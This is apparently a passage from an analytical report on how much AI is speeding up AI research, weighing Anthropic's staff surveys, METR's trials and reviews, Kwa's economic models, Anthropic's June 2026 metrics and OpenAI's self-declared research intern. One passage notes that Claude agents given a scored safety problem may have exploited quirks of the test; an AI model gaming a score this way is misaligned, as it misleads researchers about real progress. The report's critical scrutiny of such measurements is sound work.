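With *L* = 4, the formula makes research about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic used as its threshold for dramatic acceleration. With Greenblatt's own figure of 1.55, progress is only about 1.18 times as fast. Greenblatt said that if he believed the 4x figure, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI can take over coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

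Anthropic drew a much calmer conclusion from the same survey. It estimated in its system card that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula gives a threshold of only about 5.3x, and he understood that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give around 8x. The gap is too large to come from small differences in assumptions. Greenblatt considers an exponent as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible, and even then a 40x acceleration would more than double the pace of progress. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters far less than its critics do, or the 4x was never a measure of labour acceleration. Greenblatt acknowledged the second possibility and asked the company to say so if the survey was mostly capturing "vibes".

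His argument also depends on the exponent. If it is 0.7, which he also finds somewhat plausible, a real 4x would already have taken Anthropic slightly past a doubling. If it is 0.3, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, and a real 4x would be much less alarming. The formula implies that 4x would probably have had large consequences, but it would take separate evidence to show that they didn't occur.

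Greenblatt based his estimate on his own judgement and on his impression that Anthropic employees who had thought about it carefully would say something closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He described the estimate as low-confidence and imprecise. An outsider's guess at what insiders privately believe is a weak measurement, though it may still be better than a quick Slack poll.

In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reached a higher estimate from different evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research, and all of them gave a researcher uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. But he assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, which Anthropic itself doubts. Colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion,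 and Kwa says that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

By autumn, Greenblatt looked somewhat too cautious. Thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, whereas METR's central estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The October estimate does not support the March figure, because Anthropic had much newer models by October, but it suggests that outsiders can discount staff surveys too heavily.

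### A survey that leaned towards caution

A company trying to show that its models are safe benefits when its staff give low estimates in these surveys. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near able to automate research and development, and that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was therefore very low. The model scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they could no longer settle the question, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

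METR reviewed the survey in March and April, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* focuses on a question about whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45 percent chance had to choose the same answer as one who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

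The survey's wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling its next safety level in or out, and it put the key question in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR considered these problems minor and was more concerned that people might be bad at judging what a model could do with better tools, especially a model they had not used for long.

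Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they had set the threshold too high. If misunderstandings were equally common in both directions, correcting them in only one direction would bias the result.

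One of the five never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. The accurate count was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one non-answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and removed the complaint from an updated version of its review.

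The coarse answer option also led to a misreading of the result. Todd wrote that no one thought it possible for Opus 4.6 to qualify within three months, but a respondent could have given it a 49 percent chance and still been placed in the lowest group. He reports that four respondents saw a 50 percent chance for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it suspected the numbers would fall after further discussion.

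METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that anyone had automated a dangerous field of research with it. It also objected that Anthropic had asked about the wrong danger, because AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Progress might then accelerate dramatically even though no researcher could be fully replaced.

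Anthropic's surveys don't all err toward hype. The poll about personal productivity encouraged large numbers, but the survey about replacing researchers made small ones easier to give. Anthropic may also understate the speed-up outside its surveys. METR later concluded that the company's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

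### How well people judge their own speed

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, each developer listed real tasks of an hour or two and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the developers recorded their screens and reported their time. Comparing actual times with the advance estimates helped correct for differences in task difficulty.

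The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, according to the study's abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Experts' forecasts were even further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

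This result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, on software they already knew very well. The estimate was also imprecise because only 16 developers took part, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent longer. The more lasting result is that the developers' own estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, even though they made them after doing the work.

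Correcting Anthropic's 4x for the same error gives different results depending on whether the error is treated as a ratio of speeds or a difference in time. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI but were really working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4x by that gives about 2.7x. Measured in time, they underestimated how long they took by about 40 percent of the time the work would have taken without AI. A 4x speed-up means needing 25 percent of the old time, and adding 40 points raises that to 65 percent, which is a speed-up of only about 1.5x. This almost exactly matches Greenblatt's guess, but only by coincidence. The developers were open-source volunteers using old tools, so neither correction necessarily applies to Anthropic researchers using much better ones.

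METR tried to update the trial and found that it no longer worked. The new version began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

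The bigger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. People who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

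METR's trial lost the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, so METR regards its new estimates as a probable lower bound and only very weak evidence of the size of the gain. A survey of power users has the opposite bias because it covers mostly those people and tasks. Neither method gives the average effect on a company's research staff, and the gap between trial and survey estimates is likely to widen as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

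### What other technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and founders. It published the results in May. METR asked about gains in speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and gains in value, meaning how much more useful the person's work had become in the eyes of the person, the team or its leadership.

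The median speed gain was 3x, while the three questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR had expected value gains to be smaller than speed gains, because people use AI for tasks that are quick to do and not very important, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. When asked about three dates in the same words, respondents remembered a value gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

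If ordinary technical workers were reporting a threefold speed gain, it is unsurprising that Anthropic's researchers, who had early access to a stronger model, reported 4x in March. If Anthropic's staff were also answering about speed, and the gap between speed and value was similar for them, 4x would correspond to a value gain of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This is a rough conversion between two groups with different jobs, not a measurement, but it is more informative than either accepting 4x as the value gain or dismissing the figure entirely.

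The survey also helps in judging claims as large as 12x. Seven respondents put their value gain at 10x or more on at least two questions, and METR examined each case. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI abilities that METR found hard to believe, and two gave too little detail to judge. The seventh respondent's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was in quantity or speed rather than value.

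METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the view that they corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected, or their work may be less suited to AI. The sample as a whole is weak because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI.

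Records of actual use don't rely on memory, but they are still skewed by which tasks people choose to do with AI. In an earlier study, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026, had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and compared that with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR considered these figures a soft upper bound and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because the transcripts covered only tasks for which people had chosen to use Claude Code. Someone could therefore accurately report a 12x speed-up on assisted tasks while gaining much less over the whole job.

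### What a better survey would ask

It would be better to ask staff about the value of their work. METR, for example, asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Under this question, a website that didn't matter adds nothing, but an experiment that only AI made feasible still counts. Value is harder to estimate than speed, so it helps to ask about it in more than one way. METR found that two of its value questions produced different answers when they should have matched.

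For questions about what a model could soon do, METR recommends letting respondents enter any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long respondents had used the model and with what access. If Anthropic follows up on surprising answers, METR says it should also follow up on some unsurprising ones.

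Choosing whom to survey is harder. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be better able than individual researchers to tell whether a team is delivering more. Redwood Research prefers employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. Both groups are probably better informed than a random Slack user, but their answers could be biased, because managers may have promised results from AI and people interested in forecasting may already have a view about how fast it is moving. An outside organisation could ask both groups the same questions at several companies, and survey the same people each time so that a change of respondents could not explain a rising figure.

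Greenblatt also asks companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to give the considered views of named leaders such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. If Anthropic regards a poll as low-effort, it should say so next to the number.

The most demanding proposal is to attach real consequences to the answers. METR asked its respondents how much pay they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median was 29 percent of salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It suggests also asking employers, and withdrawing the tools from some participants for a month. Anthropic could do this with a randomly chosen group of researchers, who would have less freedom to drop out than METR's volunteers did. If the multiplier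 really is 4x, each researcher would lose three-quarters of a month's output, which would be expensive for the company but easy for managers to notice.

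## Anthropic's June 2026 figures on code, tasks and experiments

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic backed up its March staff poll with counts from its code repository, logs of work sessions and results of internal tests. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. But Anthropic chose what to count, and for two of the main figures it used a Claude model to judge whether Claude had done well.

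### Eight times as much code

Anthropic says at the top of the post that its engineers merge eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase as they used to. To get this figure, it divided the lines merged in the second quarter of 2026 by the number of contributors and compared the result with an earlier period.

Anthropic is inconsistent about the baseline period. The opening gives 2021–2025 and the body gives 2024, while Kwa takes it to be 2021–2024. The last two give the same baseline, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, because output began to climb that year. The inconsistency looks like a slip, though an odd one for a headline number, and the difference it makes is probably small.

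Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average, so a few people running many agents could raise it a lot. The average is per contributor, meaning anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start coding, or occasional contributors stop, the average changes even if nobody's productivity does.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code Anthropic merged in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* takes the higher figure in its title from a footnote about leaders' estimates, which include scripts and experimental code.

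Anthropic warns in the main text that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more of them. It doesn't break the count down by team or purpose. A line in a customer app counts as much as a line in the system that trains the next model, though only the second has much to do with AI research.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because it wouldn't have made them without Claude.

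### From code to research

Kwa started from this eightfold rise when he estimated in July that AI had more than doubled researchers' output. His derivation makes clear which assumptions that conclusion needs.

He treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else (reading, thinking, designing experiments, talking to colleagues). In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function,

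research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If code grows by a factor *M* and other work doesn't grow at all, research output grows by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 that is 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result depends heavily on β. If researchers had spent only 30 percent of their time coding, the same formula would give 1.9, and at 70 percent it would give 4.3. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

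He did vary how well code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values, more of one can largely make up for less of the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour needed to explain 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
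|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The last column barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extraordinarily fast, which would free up a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people would spend most of their week coding, and a modest speed-up would be enough to produce the eightfold increase. The two effects nearly cancel when *M* is close to *e*², about 7.4, so the answer is stable partly because Anthropic's figure happens to be 8. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, and got 2.33 to 2.66.

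His argument is most open to challenge in the "impossible" row. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 on other work, and every experiment needs fixed amounts of both. If coding became instant, all 40 hours would go to the other work, so the researcher would complete twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code. Any code beyond that would go unused. Under strict bottlenecks, then, useful code and research can each at most double, which is the limit given by Amdahl's law.

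Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code, and Kwa concludes that the bottlenecks can't be strict. But the increase is equally compatible with strict bottlenecks if much of the code does little for research. Kwa's conclusion assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances research. He calls this assumption "somewhat dubious", since people may write code because it has become fun.

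In the simplest version, the inference fails if as few as half of the merged lines are padding or have no value. The researcher speed-up in that version is the square root of the growth in useful code, so it falls below 2x once useful code has grown less than fourfold.

Padding alone might be enough. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and his mixed-code model then gives a researcher speed-up of 1.84x to 2.08x.

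Low-value code would lower the estimate further. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. One colleague, Nate Rush, thinks AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might be nearly worthless. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and in his view "the argument falls apart". The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6.

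Kwa makes a decent argument that padding can't explain most of the rise in code per person after the last quarter of 2025. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level that quarter, then 5.8 times, then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at 2.5 times, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. The argument works less well for low-value code, because people will start more trivial projects as they take less effort. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5x. Rush also finds a doubling plausible, but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from one metric.

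Even the full 2.83x would only be a labour multiplier, which by Greenblatt's formula would make Anthropic's models improve about 1.5 times as fast. But Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, his estimate would rise to 3.22x.

Anthropic could settle some of this by publishing the share of time its researchers now spend coding. A share of 17 percent would point to tight bottlenecks and a share of 83 percent to loose ones. Anthropic also describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work and imagines Claude handling the rest, which is a bolder assumption than any in Kwa's model. If that were right, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would be above 10x. Anthropic offers no measurement of the fraction, so it would help to know how it arrived at the assumption.

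### What happens to extra code elsewhere

Two outside studies followed additional code further down the line than Anthropic did. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Five to seven months after developers adopted interactive agents such as Claude Code, their activity had changed as follows:

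| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +741% |
| Files changed | +187% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge a change) | +65% |
| Releases (published versions of the software) | +20% |

An increase of 741 percent means 8.4 times as many lines, which is very close to Anthropic's figure, but these developers published only 1.2 times as many releases. Wordy code can inflate the number of lines, in the table's first row, without increasing the number of releases, in the last row.

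Even the extra software that reached the public attracted little additional use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were worse or people had no more attention to give.

A release isn't a research result, and public GitHub projects differ from Anthropic in many ways, so the study doesn't justify converting 8x into 1.2x. It still challenges Kwa's argument, because it estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it, whereas Kwa thinks the value at Anthropic must be at least 0.5. With a value of 0.25, Kwa's equations would require coding to have become about 270 times faster and researchers to spend 1.5 percent of their time on it, which is absurd. Either Anthropic has looser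 bottlenecks than open-source projects do, or many of its new lines of code are worth much less than the old ones. The two elasticities describe slightly different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the study does make the low-value explanation more believable.

The other study took place inside a company and is closer to Anthropic's situation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told staff to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2.

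He and colleagues then compared each developer's change with that of other developers at the firm in the same months, to remove the effect of anything that had changed across the whole firm. Their main estimate of the gain from AI fell to 1.46x. Two stricter methods gave gains of only 14 to 18 percent, and the larger of those was not statistically significant, though the researchers think these methods count some of AI's effect as change that would have happened over time anyway. Anthropic's 8x, like the 2.09x, is a raw before-and-after comparison, and Anthropic hasn't published an adjusted figure comparable to the 1.46x.

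The firm kept up partly by having people review less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but He and colleagues say their checks "do not show the value of the added code". They also consider their results closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the firm was keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

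Human reviewers seem to be paying less attention to code at AI developers as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers left fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed traces of AI.

To ease its review bottleneck, Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed code change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic doesn't report the number of false alarms, which readers need to judge this result because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs.

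### The 76 percent success rate

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in Claude Code sessions, which it grades by difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Success on the open-ended problems reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points from about 26 percent six months earlier.

A Claude model decides which sessions succeeded, counting those where the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic explains this in the chart's caption, where it also warns that changes in workload can temporarily shift the success rate. It does not give the number of sessions, say whether the same version of Claude judged them all, or report how often engineers agreed with the verdicts. Anthropic could measure that agreement by having engineers grade a few hundred sessions themselves.

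Counting uncorrected work as successful is risky for these problems because an engineer who doesn't know what the right answer looks like may not notice a wrong one. An engineer running five agents will also interrupt each one less than an engineer running only one, which would raise the success rate even if the model hadn't improved.

But engineers probably give Claude harder problems as they come to trust it, which would bias the rate downward. A rise of 50 points is too big for missed errors alone to explain, so Claude very likely did get much better at this work, though the 76 percent figure itself is less certain.

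Anthropic's example from this category is impressive. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic says would normally take two or three days. But Anthropic chose the example, and one success can't show what happened in the other 24 percent of sessions.

### The 52-fold speed-up

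Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

This is the best-designed measurement in the post. It scores each model using timing and a fixed set of correctness checks, and every model starts from the same code. The result could easily have been unfavorable to Anthropic if a new model had done no better than the last.

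Anthropic explains in a footnote that the 52x speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, that it should not be taken for a real-world training speed-up, and that it is "not the figure to anchor on". If a script wastes 98 percent of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times faster. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains frontier models. When AlphaEvolve worked on Gemini's real training code, it saved only 1 percent of the training time.

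In the main text, Anthropic says Claude has become "superhuman" at this part of research. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that Claude gets much further than a skilled person does in an afternoon. Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a week, how long Claude ran, or what the run cost. It could publish the starting script when it retires the test, so that outsiders could repeat the whole experiment with any model they can access.

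### Better next steps, in moments chosen for human mistakes

The companies agree that AI is weakest at deciding what to do next, so Anthropic's attempt to measure this matters more than another coding score. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

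Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these 129 moments, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic says in the main text that it deliberately picked moments when the human's choice could have been better, and that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. In a footnote, it adds that it ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent of them.

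Anthropic included that second set to check that the judge wasn't simply partial to Claude, and it does suggest that. It also allows a rough estimate of how Claude would do in an ordinary session. If *f* is the share of decisions that are detours, and the two sets stand for all decisions, Claude's suggestion is better in

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

of them. If one decision in five is a detour, that comes to 29 percent. Claude would win more than half the time only if researchers were going astray in over two-thirds of their decisions. A second opinion that is good mostly when the researcher has gone wrong could still be valuable, but the researcher doesn't know at the time which moments those are.

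The 64 percent is probably too high and the 20 percent too low, because nobody carried out Claude's suggestions. The judge knew how the human's step had turned out but had to imagine the result of Claude's. Claude's suggestion only had to look sensible to beat a human step that had failed, but even a suggestion as good as a successful human step had no result to support it. To measure the error, Anthropic would have to run some of the suggested steps and compare the results.

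### The project that closed 97 percent of a gap

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Researchers score a method by the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

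The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent accuracy and the ceiling 80, recovering 97 percent of the gap would mean reaching 79.4 percent.

The agents recovered 97 percent, while two human researchers had recovered 23 percent in about a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours together, so the agents had ten times as long. The result is still impressive, since $22.50 an hour is cheap for research and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

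Anthropic includes serious caveats in the main text. The result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models", which are the models that people would need to supervise. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic calls this direction-setting and says it was the only meaningful human contribution, but finding a question whose answers a program can score is often the hard part of research. Once there is a score, agents can try hundreds of ideas against it, and some will score well by exploiting quirks of the test. That could explain why the result didn't transfer cleanly, although methods often stop working at larger scale for other reasons. Anthropic's June post doesn't say whether the humans' method transferred any better.

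### Which caveats reached readers

Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses of its figures, but it put some of the most important caveats where few people would read them. Another example is its use of results from METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. Anthropic writes that the length of tasks models can "reliably complete" has been doubling roughly every four months, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. It explains in a footnote that a model counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, which is not what most people mean by reliable. Anthropic adds that the trend looks the same at an 80 percent success rate.

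| Figure | Caveat | Where Anthropic put it | The Decoder | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x the code | Overstates the productivity gain | Main text | Kept | Dropped |
| 76% success | A Claude model was the judge | Chart caption | Dropped | Dropped |
| 52x speed-up | Not a real-world training speed-up | Footnote | Dropped | Figure not reported |
| 64% better next steps | Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone astray | Main text | Kept | Dropped |
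| 64% better next steps | About 20% when the human's move was strong | Footnote | Dropped | Dropped |
| 97% of the gap | Did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models | Main text | Figure not reported | Dropped |
| 12-hour tasks | Success only half the time | Footnote | Dropped | Dropped |

Neither article reported that Claude lost about four times out of five when the researcher already had a good idea, though two articles are a small sample. The Next Web described the detours as "difficult junctures", which makes the 64 percent sound like the result of a fair contest. The Decoder's reporter did draw on the footnotes for the 90 percent figure and a warning that developers overestimate their own gains.

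Anthropic itself dropped one caveat. In the body of the post, it says that staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but that many believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is roughly equal now. In a highlighted line, Anthropic presents that view as fact without mentioning the disagreement, and The Decoder quoted that line.

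## OpenAI's research intern and other targets that companies graded themselves

The 76 percent success rate in Anthropic's June figures is better than 26 percent, but Anthropic never said what number would count as failure. A target announced in advance looks more like a test, because the company can publicly miss it. OpenAI set such a target in October 2025 and declared it met ten months later. Dario Amodei made a similar commitment in March 2025, when he forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. OpenAI and Amodei both left important terms undefined, so each company could choose what those terms meant once the deadline arrived.

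### The October 2025 target

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's internal goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a significant amount of compute (transcript in OpenAI, 2025). Altman called this an "intern-level AI research assistant".

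The next day Altman wrote that the intern would be "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models, in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal. Most companies say less about the chance of missing their targets. But neither he nor Pachocki said which tasks the intern would do, how often it would have to succeed or how much help it could have.

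Other people filled in the details. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* interpreted the plan as hundreds of thousands of automated "interns", although Altman's number referred to chips. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a system for tasks that would take a person a few days. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. That may well be true, but the standard is easy to meet if most of the tasks are short.

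### "Instrumental in creating itself"

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI explained that its staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results, which is a weaker claim than the quoted phrase may suggest.

So early versions of the model helped people finish the later one. This is useful engineering work, but OpenAI didn't claim that the model had designed its own training, and it gave no estimate of the time saved. In the system card it published with the model, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach the High level for self-improvement, which is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The two statements don't conflict, since almost any useful debugging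 tool could be called "instrumental", but they leave very different impressions.

In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI didn't mention this anywhere in GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where a reader would look for evidence about AI-driven research.

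### What OpenAI declared met

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it now had its research intern. It defined the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

| Date | Description of the intern | What would show that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers | Researchers' output with and without it |
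| 29 October 2025 | Runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs | The compute it uses |
| March 2026 | Handles tasks that would take a person a few days | Success on tasks of that length |
| 6 September 2026 | Can do well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | At least some successes on such tasks |

Pachocki's original goal was about the effect on researchers, whereas the September definition is about what the system can do. A tool could meet the definition without achieving the goal. If an agent finishes a three-day task, but a researcher spends two days specifying it and another day checking the result, the researcher has saved no time. OpenAI writes that agents seem to be accelerating its research, but it presents this as an impression that many staff share and doesn't include it in the definition. It also gives no GPU count for the intern.

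In OpenAI's favour, the "few days" figure was already circulating by March, so the company did not invent it in September to fit its results. The word "intern" also implies supervision. The bigger problem is the word "can", which applies to an agent that finishes one three-day task in twenty as well as to one that finishes nineteen. OpenAI didn't set a success rate, a minimum share of long tasks or a limit on human help.

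The claim has since appeared in a stronger form. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) covers an October paper on automated AI research by Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others, including Pachocki, who signed in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom's Greek account, the paper cites a report by OpenAI that its systems were systematically completing research tasks that would take its staff days. OpenAI had said only that its system could do such tasks under human direction.

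Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. It suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before. That would be a good test of the pace of progress, but it wouldn't show how much of any change came from the intern and how much from extra chips.

### Hours, dollars and experiments

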